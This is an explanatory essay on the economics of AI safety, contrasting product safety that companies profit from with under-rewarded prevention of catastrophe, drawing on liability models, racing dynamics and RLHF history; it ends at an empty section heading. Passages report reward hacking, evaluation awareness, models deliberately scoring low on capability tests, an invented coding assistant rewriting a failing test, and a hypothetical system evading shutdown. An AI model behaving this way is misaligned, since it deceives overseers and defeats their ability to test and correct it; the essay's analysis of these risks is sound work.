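# How far commercially rewarded AI safety diverges from reducing catastrophic risk

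## What is meant by product safety and by catastrophic risk

AI companies call many kinds of work "safety". Some of it pays for itself, because businesses will pay more for a chatbot that answers correctly and keeps data private. Other safety work aims to prevent disasters that would mostly harm people who aren't the company's customers. People who study AI disagree about how much these kinds of work overlap, and therefore about how much protection from disaster the public can expect from companies' normal pursuit of business.

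A small dispute in British Columbia illustrates harm in the ordinary course of business. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the airline's policy allowed no claims after the journey. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) records that an Air Canada representative conceded within three months that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada never explained what sort of software the chatbot was, so it may have been much simpler than a current language model. The person who lost money was a customer who had a screenshot, knew whom to complain to,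 and could make the company pay through a tribunal that charged him $125 in fees.

Suppose a model helps someone develop a pathogen, and that person releases it in a city. The user has no reason to complain to the company. Months may pass between the conversation and the outbreak, and investigators may never connect them. Even if they do, the victims have no contract with the company to sue on, they must show that the model's help made a difference, and the damage may exceed everything the company owns. Nobody knows how likely this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The report also says it is difficult to judge how far material obstacles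 still hold novices back.

### The terms

Product safety covers the qualities of an AI product whose failure harms the customer or the seller, such as reliability, data security and inoffensive output. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, so a computer failure that killed nobody would qualify if it caused enough economic damage.

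Catastrophes of this sort are tail risks, or outcomes with low probability and very large harm. They are hard to manage because a dangerous system can run for years without incident. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot error that costs $10 and happens 100 million times a year does $1 billion of damage. A disaster that would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has the same expected annual cost. The chatbot's owner hears about the error every day, but the owner of the dangerous system has a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and that record would suggest the system is safe.

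Misuse and misalignment are causes of harm, and the harm from either can be small or enormous. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool. Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is its absence. The table gives an invented example of each.

| | Harm to the customer or the seller | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
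| Misuse | A prankster coaxes a shop's chatbot into obscenities and posts the screenshots | A group develops a pathogen with a model's help and releases it |
| Misalignment | A coding assistant rewrites a failing test so that its faulty program passes | A system evades every attempt to shut it down, and nobody regains control |

Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information, but the case fits neither row. Nobody abused the chatbot, and nothing in the ruling suggests that it was pursuing an aim of its own. Much of product safety consists of fixing this kind of unreliability.

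The definition of alignment also leaves open whose intentions an AI should follow. Bengio and colleagues allow that the term may refer to the intentions of developers, users, or society as a whole, and developers and users do not always want the same thing. A model that helps a user poison someone is aligned with that user but with hardly anyone else. Much of the argument over whether obedient AI is safe depends on whose intentions the speaker has in mind.

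### One word for all of it

"Safety" can cover everything in the table as well as ordinary unreliability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on what makes research count as AI safety. Many researchers would agree that it means preventing any kind of harm from AI. In practice, they argue, the same people often reserve the word for catastrophes that future systems might cause, and treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) restricts safety to unintended harm and classes deliberate misuse as a security problem, while the glossary of Bengio and colleagues includes both under safety. Engineers who build aircraft or weapons use an older standard, freedom from intolerable risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI developers have replaced this standard with something closer to whether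 the system does what they intended.

Company documents also use "safety" in both senses. The safety frameworks in which AI companies describe how they will manage dangerous capabilities deal mainly with catastrophe, but a safety evaluation of a language model may test for both hate speech and instructions to make dangerous chemicals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covered both kinds of risk in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that the filing lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the company's risk factors and adds that these could expose it to product liability and damage its reputation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* treated this as an extraordinary admission. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in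 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and presents alignment mostly as an ordinary problem.

When a company announces that it has doubled its safety staff, readers can't tell which risks the new people are working on. They may be stopping leaks of customer data, or they may be checking whether the next model could help with a bioweapon. A critic who accuses the company of neglecting safety and a spokesman who calls its products safer than ever may both be right, if the critic means catastrophic risk and the spokesman means product safety.

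Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to dividing the field here. They regard the boundary between social and catastrophic harms as arbitrary, and they want people to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. That is reasonable advice about what deserves research. But an analysis of incentives has to consider who suffers the harm and who pays to prevent it, and the boundary matters for those questions.

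### How a frontier developer earns money

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It charges for them in three main ways. Individuals subscribe to a chatbot. Programmers and businesses connect their own software to the model and pay per token, a unit of the information the model processes. Large organisations sign enterprise contracts that set terms for many employees or for heavy use.

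Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The company expects usage fees to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch point out that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time, so a fault that irritates a big customer can quickly cost the developer money.

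Anthropic depends on investors as well as customers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that computing power is the company's largest expense. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, which investors had to cover. It is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh other interests against those of stockholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The legal form alone does not show how much that duty constrains the company when money is at stake.

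### How a model is made

Developers first collect and filter text, images and other material, mostly from the internet. They then pretrain a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, on this material. A language model learns at this stage by predicting the next piece of text. When a prediction is poor, the training algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units, repeating this process over billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that contains a great deal of information but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant should.

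The model learns the behavior through further training, in which developers may show it worked examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely. RLHF is useful because people can often recognise a good answer that they would struggle to write. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the human judge with an automatic check that the answer is correct.

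Developers then test the model, and in practice they alternate between training and testing until it meets their specification. Some tests measure how useful the model is, and others check whether it has dangerous abilities or will help with dangerous requests. Before release, the developer usually adds software around the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests and replies. After release, the developer monitors how people use the product and corrects faults.

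This process relies on what developers can measure, which leaves room for two problems. The first is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training or test signal without doing the intended task. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behavior. In 2025, outside researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model some nonsensical tasks, and it wrote in its reasoning that they might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. These laboratory results do not establish how often models behave this way in normal use, but they make a good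 test score harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it is being tested.

### Two propositions

The complaint that commercial AI safety neglects catastrophe combines two claims, which need separate evidence.

One claim is that companies do less to prevent catastrophes than society would want. What society would want here means spending on prevention until another dollar would avert less than a dollar of expected harm, counting harm to everyone, including people not yet born. One reason to expect a shortfall is that companies have little incentive to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which they wrote while all three were at OpenAI.

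The other claim is that spillover is weak, meaning that the safety work companies do for profit does little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Whether this is true depends mostly on the technology, for instance on whether the training that makes a chatbot polite and accurate also makes its more powerful successors less likely to escape control.

Product safety can greatly benefit people other than the customer and still protect them less than they would want. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people inside. Drivers pay for good brakes to protect themselves, and pedestrians benefit too, but a carmaker may still spend less on protecting pedestrians than the pedestrians would choose. Similarly, ordinary product work might halve the chance of an AI catastrophe when society would have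 wanted it cut by 90%.

Conversely, a company might do enough about catastrophic risk even if nothing it does for its customers affects that risk. The law might require it, or the company's founders and staff might care about the outcome. Askell and colleagues think it implausible that AI companies care only about profit, and expect their other motives to push mostly towards caution. There would also be no shortfall if the danger were so small that society wanted very little prevention.

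The distinction matters to governments and donors deciding what to fund. If there is a shortfall but spillover is strong, they could reduce the danger by paying for more of the work companies already do. If spillover is weak, paying for that work would improve products but leave the danger about the same.

There are three main positions on these claims. The first is that markets underpay for preventing catastrophe and that the work they do pay for helps little. The second is that an AI that does what its users intend is both the better product and the safer one, so the two aims largely coincide. The third falls between them and holds that the aims overlap more when failures are more visible. Five points of evidence help in choosing between these positions: which research companies have reason to fund, what misbehaving products have cost their makers, whether removing visible faults also removes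 their causes, whether the most profitable capabilities are also the dangerous ones, and what companies do when caution costs them money.

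## The case that markets underpay for preventing catastrophe

The argument that companies do too little to prevent catastrophe rests on the assumption that a company weighs the cost of a precaution against what the company itself would lose without it. If most of the losses in a disaster would fall on other people, even a careful AI company will turn down precautions that those people would want it to take.

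Some people who are wary of regulation make this argument too. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, described himself to 80,000 Hours as a regulation sceptic. He took a job at OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example he gave before that move. In it, a malicious user carries out a cyberattack with one of Anthropic's models and does $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company would be bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so Ball thinks it has little incentive to spend substantial money now on preventing the attack.

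### The company's calculation

Suppose a company spends x dollars on preventing a disaster, and p(x) is the chance that the disaster happens anyway. The disaster would do total harm H. The company would suffer a loss L through lawsuits, fines and departing customers. It does best by making x + p(x)L as small as possible, which means spending until the last dollar saves it one dollar of expected loss:

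−p′(x) × L = 1

Here −p′(x) is the fall in probability that one more dollar buys. Society would want the company to keep spending until −p′(x) × H = 1. If each dollar reduces risk by less than the one before it, and L is smaller than H, the company stops too early.

The company's loss, L, can be smaller than the harm, H, for two reasons. The company may bear only a share s of the harm, and it cannot lose more than everything it has, A. Together, these give L = min(sH, A).

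Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. When s is low, most of the harm is external. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to assess whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. A biased program harms the accused, who didn't choose it, and the court that bought it may never notice. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to one company. Askell and colleagues also mention that Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition in 2018. The company thought that others could use the technology to violate privacy or suppress political speech, and safeguards against such misuse might cost a developer more than they earned it. A law requiring safeguards from all developers would have removed the disadvantage to those that added them.

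For a catastrophe that investigators could trace, s might be fairly high, because survivors would sue, governments would impose penalties and customers would leave. The second limit then matters more, because the company can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof, and the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that the threat of a lawsuit gives such a defendant too little reason to take care. Askell and colleagues apply this to AI in a footnote, saying companies may give too little weight to catastrophic failures if their ability to pay caps the expected cost.

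Ball's figures, combined with invented probabilities and costs, can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of the $5 trillion attack from 1% to 0.5%. The expected benefit to society is half a percent of $5 trillion, or $25 billion, which is far more than the programme costs. The company can lose only its $800 billion, so its own expected benefit is $4 billion and it declines to fund the programme.

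The same company considers another $10 billion programme, which would stop its chatbot from making embarrassing mistakes. The programme would cut the chance of losing customers worth $40 billion from 50% to 20%. That reduction is worth 30% of $40 billion, or $12 billion, to the company, so it buys the programme. Society may gain less than $12 billion, since many of the customers would have moved to a competitor.

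The example sets the company's incentive high, because it assumes that the courts would make the company pay until it had nothing left. If the company bore only a tenth of the harm, it would lose $500 billion, and the first programme would be worth $2.5 billion to it. The cap on its losses also affects which precautions it chooses. Suppose it could limit the attack's damage to $1 trillion without making an attack less likely. At a 1% chance of attack, this would save society an expected $40 billion but save the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

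Baker agrees with Ball about the structure but objects to the words "little incentive". Baker gives the attack a 1 in 10,000 chance and caps the company's losses at $400 billion, because much of its market value is goodwill that would disappear before the claims reached $800 billion. The expected loss is then $500 million for society and $40 million for the company, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. If early spending removes much more risk than later spending, as Baker assumes, the company would spend $13.3 million and society would want it to spend $35.2 million, only about 2.6 times as much.

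The shortfall in spending looks modest, but in Baker's model it leaves an attack 12.5 times as likely as society would choose. The company stops spending more once its own expected loss has fallen to $8.7 million. Society would continue until everyone's combined expected loss had fallen to that amount, and it has 12.5 times as much at stake. The company's self-interested spending still removes more than three-quarters of the original risk. These results depend on the curve Baker assumed for how spending reduces risk, and nobody has measured the real one.

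The company's value also changes. Khomyn's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks* reports an expected valuation of up to $2 trillion, two and a half times Ball's figure. At $2 trillion, the company would gain $10 billion from the programme that cuts the chance of the attack to 0.5%, which is exactly what the programme costs. A company therefore has more reason to prevent a disaster of a fixed size as it grows. But it may grow because its models become more capable, and more capable models may also be able to do more damage.

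The cap also applies to shareholders, who under limited liability can lose only what they invested. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, objects that society grants limited liability on the premise that companies insure against the harm they do or otherwise compensate for it, which nobody could do after human extinction. Insurance and stricter liability are among the proposed remedies.

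### Nobody can sell survival to one customer

Outsiders may not pay for their safety even if they value it this highly. The neighbours of a noisy workshop can club together to buy it soundproofing, but the $25 billion benefit in the example is shared by everyone the attack might harm. Divided among 8 billion people, it comes to about $3 each. Each of them would gain if everybody contributed $1.25 to cover the programme's cost, but would gain slightly more if everybody else contributed and they did not.

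This makes prevention a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they pay and that one person's protection takes nothing from another's. Paul Samuelson stated the condition for supplying the right amount of such a good in 1954. Society should buy more until the benefits of the last unit, added up over everyone who enjoys it, equal the cost of that unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

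The $10 billion programme can't be sold the way a loaf of bread can, because no single customer values it at anything near its cost. A business choosing between two chatbots might want the world to be safer, but it would pay all of any price difference and receive only a tiny part of the benefit from choosing the safer developer.

Governments can solve this problem inside their borders by taxing people and buying the good for them, as they do with national defence. But preventing extinction benefits every country, so governments are tempted to leave it to one another, just as individuals are. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, describes how each government has reason to hope that others will pay for safer laboratories or controls on advanced AI. A country that acts pays out of this year's budget for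 a benefit spread across the world and over many years.

Most of the people who might benefit from preventing a catastrophe don't exist yet. According to the lecture, future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue over the risk. They also can't complain to a company that endangers them or pay one that protects them. Their interests count only to the extent that living people care about them.

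Philosophers disagree about how much future generations should count. On what Derek Parfit called the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist can't be worse off. Even someone who accepts the total view can give the distant future almost no weight by discounting, which means counting benefits for less the later they arrive. Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive today. The claim that companies underspend doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because the cyberattack in Ball's example would hurt people who are already alive. Giving weight to future generations makes the shortfall larger.

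### Copying and racing

Research results are partly public goods too. If a company spends a year finding a way to detect dangerous behavior in its models and publishes the method, its competitors can use it without paying for the research. The Australian Treasury lecture argues that this weakens the incentive to invest in defences, because much of the benefit goes to rivals and future generations, while the developer of a new capability can collect profits or gain a strategic advantage.

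The contrast is less sharp than that, because rivals also copy profitable ideas and companies keep some safety methods secret. A company that feared a disaster caused by another company's model would want competitors to copy its safeguards. Copying reduces the commercial return on safety research, but it also lets one company's work protect the users of every other company's models, so society gets more from each dollar spent.

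Competition also makes delay expensive. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, described this to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models in a market worth $100 billion in profit. If they release at the same time, each earns $50 billion. If one spends three more months on testing and the other doesn't, the first to release earns $70 billion and the other earns $30 billion. The extra testing reduces a company's expected accident losses from $8 billion to $3 billion. The table shows what a company can expect to keep after these losses.

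| | Its rival tests | Its rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests | $47 billion | $27 billion |
| The company releases at once | $62 billion | $42 billion |

The company gains $15 billion by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so each ends up with $42 billion instead of the $47 billion each would have had if both had run the tests. The expected losses here are only the companies' own. Neither company counts the losses that outsiders bear.

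Competition often traps sellers in this way, and others benefit. A price war leaves companies poorer and customers better off, which is one reason antitrust law forbids sellers to agree on prices. Askell and colleagues argue that a race to cut safety precautions is different because it harms people outside the companies. In the worst case, they suggest, rivals would keep cutting until even the winner barely benefited.

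The result depends on how much a head start is worth. If early release moved $3 billion from one company to the other instead of $20 billion, a company that rushed while its rival tested would end up with $45 billion, less than the $47 billion it would have had if it had tested too. With these numbers, the dilemma disappears once the head start is worth less than $5 billion. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they cite research finding that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes and know more about the market and the rules. They also note that a company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

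Large fixed costs make delaying a new model more expensive. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part is about $3.5 billion a month, which the company would owe whether or not it had a new model to sell.

Extinction would also kill a company's owners, so they have a reason for caution beyond financial loss. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that this may not stop them, because the personal downside of adding a little risk can be small compared with the benefits, and others may take the risk anyway.

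### Why ordinary incentives for safe products weaken

Carmakers and drug companies also compete, and their products can also hurt outsiders. Askell and colleagues ask why those industries don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have together made companies bear more of the cost of failure, which keeps safety above a minimum that most people accept. They expect the same forces to act on AI companies, but more weakly.

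Customers can reward safe products only if they can recognise them. An airline passenger can't inspect the aircraft's software. Someone buying an AI model is in much the same position, and even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network gave a particular answer. Buyers can learn about common faults by seeing which products fail, but this doesn't work for a rare disaster that can't be undone.

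The developer may also not know how dangerous its product is. A company that is overconfident about its model will underspend on precautions even if it would have to pay for all the harm. Making the company richer or more liable wouldn't solve this problem. Better measurement might, but the cap on losses would still distort the decisions of a company that knew the risks perfectly.

Regulators lack the same knowledge, so they may set rules that are too strict or too lax. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily, and that rules written in response to accidents may arrive too late. They also consider that progress might come in a sudden leap. A company that expected its next model to put it ten years ahead in offensive cyber capabilities would have little reason to care what customers thought of the last one. The threat of a court judgment would deter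 it only if courts survived the accident and could enforce the judgment.

When Askell and colleagues wrote this in 2019, there was little regulation aimed specifically at AI. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. They also counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Companies therefore put some effort into catastrophic risk without a law requiring it, but a voluntary framework lets each company decide how much of that effort to keep up if it became expensive.

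Khomyn goes further, writing that without mandatory standards, companies' investments in safety will deliver negative returns. That is too strong if "safety" includes product safety. The programme that stopped the chatbot's embarrassing mistakes cost $10 billion and returned $12 billion, without a regulator requiring it. The economic argument applies to precautions that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them.

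Askell and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that companies seek only profit. They worry that if everybody expects companies to care only about money, companies may start to behave that way.

### How much society should spend

The size of the shortfall depends on how much society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to calculate this with the method governments use for road safety and pollution. The method starts from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more.

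By this measure, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, while average output per person is about $85,000 a year. Jones concludes that people should be willing to give up more than a year's income to eliminate a 1% risk of extinction with certainty. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) by limiting their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The pandemic killed 1.3 million people in the United States. At $10 million each, those deaths alone amount to a loss of $13 trillion, more than six times the highest valuation reported for Anthropic.

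Prevention may not work, so Jones builds a model in which spending reduces the risk by an uncertain amount. One person, who stands for the whole population, decides how much income to give up during a period of danger. At the end of the period extinction either happens or doesn't. With spending x the chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, N is the number of people who contribute, and α sets how quickly the money works. The person spends until giving up another dollar of consumption hurts as much as the extra chance of survival is worth.

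In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones counts only people now alive. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which still leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. The table shows what happens when he changes one input at a time.

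| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, equal in number to the present population, also counts | 29.5% |

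More effective prevention can lower the optimal level of spending. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, optimal spending falls to 12.5% of GDP, because less money is needed.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. The results split this way because, in his model, spending is worthwhile only if the value of the lives at stake, multiplied by the effectiveness of the money, exceeds a threshold. In the baseline case, that product is about three times the threshold. If the risk were 0.1%, or if prevention worked only a fifth as well, the best policy would be to spend nothing.

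The version Jones published as a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* keeps his main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. Gilson puts this at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, presented at a conference, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises the paper for tackling an important question with little data but doubts the parallel with Covid-19. The deaths from the virus were plain to see, and people knew what they gave up by staying at home. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what to spend money on to reduce it. Climate change might be a closer comparison, and he puts American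 spending on that at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

The risk figure is the weakest input to Jones's estimate. Jones uses 1% as a cautious benchmark, while AI researchers in a large survey gave a median of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Lashkari lists biases that could distort such answers, including overconfidence and question wording, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions came from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects more broadly to seemingly precise claims of catastrophe and calls for close study of how a disaster would happen, though it accepts that people could do terrible damage with AI tools. These doubts weaken Jones's estimate much more than they weaken Ball's argument, which depends only on a harm larger than the company, not on any chance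 of extinction.

Some of Lashkari's other points could raise the estimate. He asks whether human extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive, and whether people who don't know the probability should plan for the worst plausible one. He also notes that society will learn about the danger over time, whereas the population in Jones's model decides only once.

More evidence may not soon settle how much markets underpay for preventing catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Some of the risks they cover have already led to documented harm, and others remain uncertain but could be severe.

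Even with a better estimate of the risk, Jones's model could not show how far companies fall short, because it contains no companies. One person chooses for everyone, so the model estimates what society should want but not what the market supplies. In his closing remarks, Jones says that AI developers' actions clearly have huge effects on outsiders, and that without intervention the outcome could almost certainly be improved for some people without making anyone worse off. That is a reasonable inference from the economics of externalities, but his calculations don't test it. Lashkari asks directly whether private decisions are inefficient and what the spillovers are.

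He also doubts that anyone can separate spending on prevention from spending on AI. When he commented, all investment in AI was about 1% of American GDP, so Jones's minimum for prevention would have equaled all of it. Most measures that experts propose for reducing the danger would also change how companies develop their models. For example, a company that trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully may record the cost as product development, though some of that money might belong in Jones's total.

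## The case that safe AI and good products largely coincide

Training language models to follow instructions started as safety research and is now a routine part of making a product. People who think safe AI and good products largely coincide often begin with this history. If they are right, companies competing to sell useful systems will also reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if they spend far less on preventing it than Jones recommends.

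### Safety research that made products sell

OpenAI's GPT-3 was a base model and did not reliably follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story ideas. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to fix this. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers to 33,000. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 to produce answers that this second model scored highly, and the resulting model, InstructGPT, wrote the story about the frog.

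On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest version of InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, work on alignment was then a better investment than training a larger model.

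They also measured an alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. RLHF initially made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining into the RLHF training. They wanted to keep the tax low because developers might not adopt a safety technique that made their models much worse.

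Customers mostly got obedience from this training, so its effect on safety depended on the user's intentions. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that their models' greatest limitation may be that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When the researchers asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it did no better, and when they asked for toxic text it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

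Developers later trained their models to refuse harmful requests, and they had commercial reasons for that too. Nathan Labenz tested an early version of GPT-4 that was "purely helpful" and found it "totally amoral". At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow AI progress. OpenAI would have struggled to sell that version to the public.

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, generalises from this history in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025). It argues that some alignment techniques have a negative tax, meaning they make a system more capable as well as better behaved. Leading developers adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete, whether or not they cared about alignment. AE Studio compares this with solar power, which people long dismissed as a luxury. The cost of solar fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and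 in many places buyers now choose it because it is cheap.

The essay lists ten research papers as further evidence, but most of them are about getting better answers. In one, a model solved mathematics problems more accurately when it checked each step of its reasoning. In another, researchers trained models to criticise wrong solutions instead of imitating right ones, and these models matched others trained on far more data. A third is about reducing the alignment tax of RLHF, and so assumes that the tax exists. More accurate reasoning improves a product and might make the system easier to trust, but it would also help a misaligned system plan. AE Studio concedes in a footnote that such methods are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for aligning superintelligent systems, and that better capabilities can give a model more ways around human oversight.

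A similar idea is the alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful future systems and to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. A windfall needn't make the system more capable, because customers may pay more for one they can trust. For example, the research assistant Elicit breaks a research task into small steps that a person can inspect, which its customers want because they stake their reputations on the results. Supporters think companies miss many windfalls, because start-ups plan only a few months ahead and a company that finds a profitable technique has reason to keep it secret. Researchers could therefore reduce risk by finding more windfalls and publicising them.

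A profitable safety technique may not make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. "Alignment tax" can mean how much alignment work reduces a product's usefulness, and this was clearly negative for InstructGPT, which alignment work made more useful. It can also mean the difference in cost between the easiest safe system powerful enough to transform society and the easiest dangerous one. A third meaning is the extra cost developers should expect in making the kind of powerful system they are likely to build safe.

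Suppose the easiest dangerous system to build would cost $100 billion and the easiest safe one $130 billion, and a new training technique cuts $20 billion from both. Every developer will want the technique, and it has a negative tax in the sense that applies to InstructGPT. But the safe system still costs $30 billion more, and both will probably arrive sooner. The technique would narrow the gap only if it saved more on the safe system. The same problem arises with the third meaning. If developers were likely to spend $120 billion on a powerful system of any kind, but $160 billion if it had to be safe, saving $20 billion on both would leave the extra cost at $40 billion.

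The commercial value of RLHF is disputed. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on the technique against critics who thought it had done more harm than good, partly because it had made AI more profitable and so sped up its development. Christiano replied that RLHF was "not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder methods. He expected RLHF to become more important over time, but also thought it increasingly likely that others would have developed it anyway. He believed the ChatGPT team would have found RLHF or something equally good without his work.

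A critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much to speed up AI as $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by 2% to 5%. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly what people can, would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". He took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF would not sell, but the evidence is weak because it relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney.

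Either answer gives some support to the convergence view. If RLHF was essential to ChatGPT, then safety research produced one of the most successful software products ever. If others would have invented RLHF anyway, then the market can supply this kind of alignment without help from people who worry about catastrophe. But in both cases RLHF made AI more attractive to investors, and Christiano warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. His main worry was that an AI trained to earn high reward might disempower humanity to get it, and ChatGPT's popularity is little evidence about whether that would happen.

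### Businesses that buy agents

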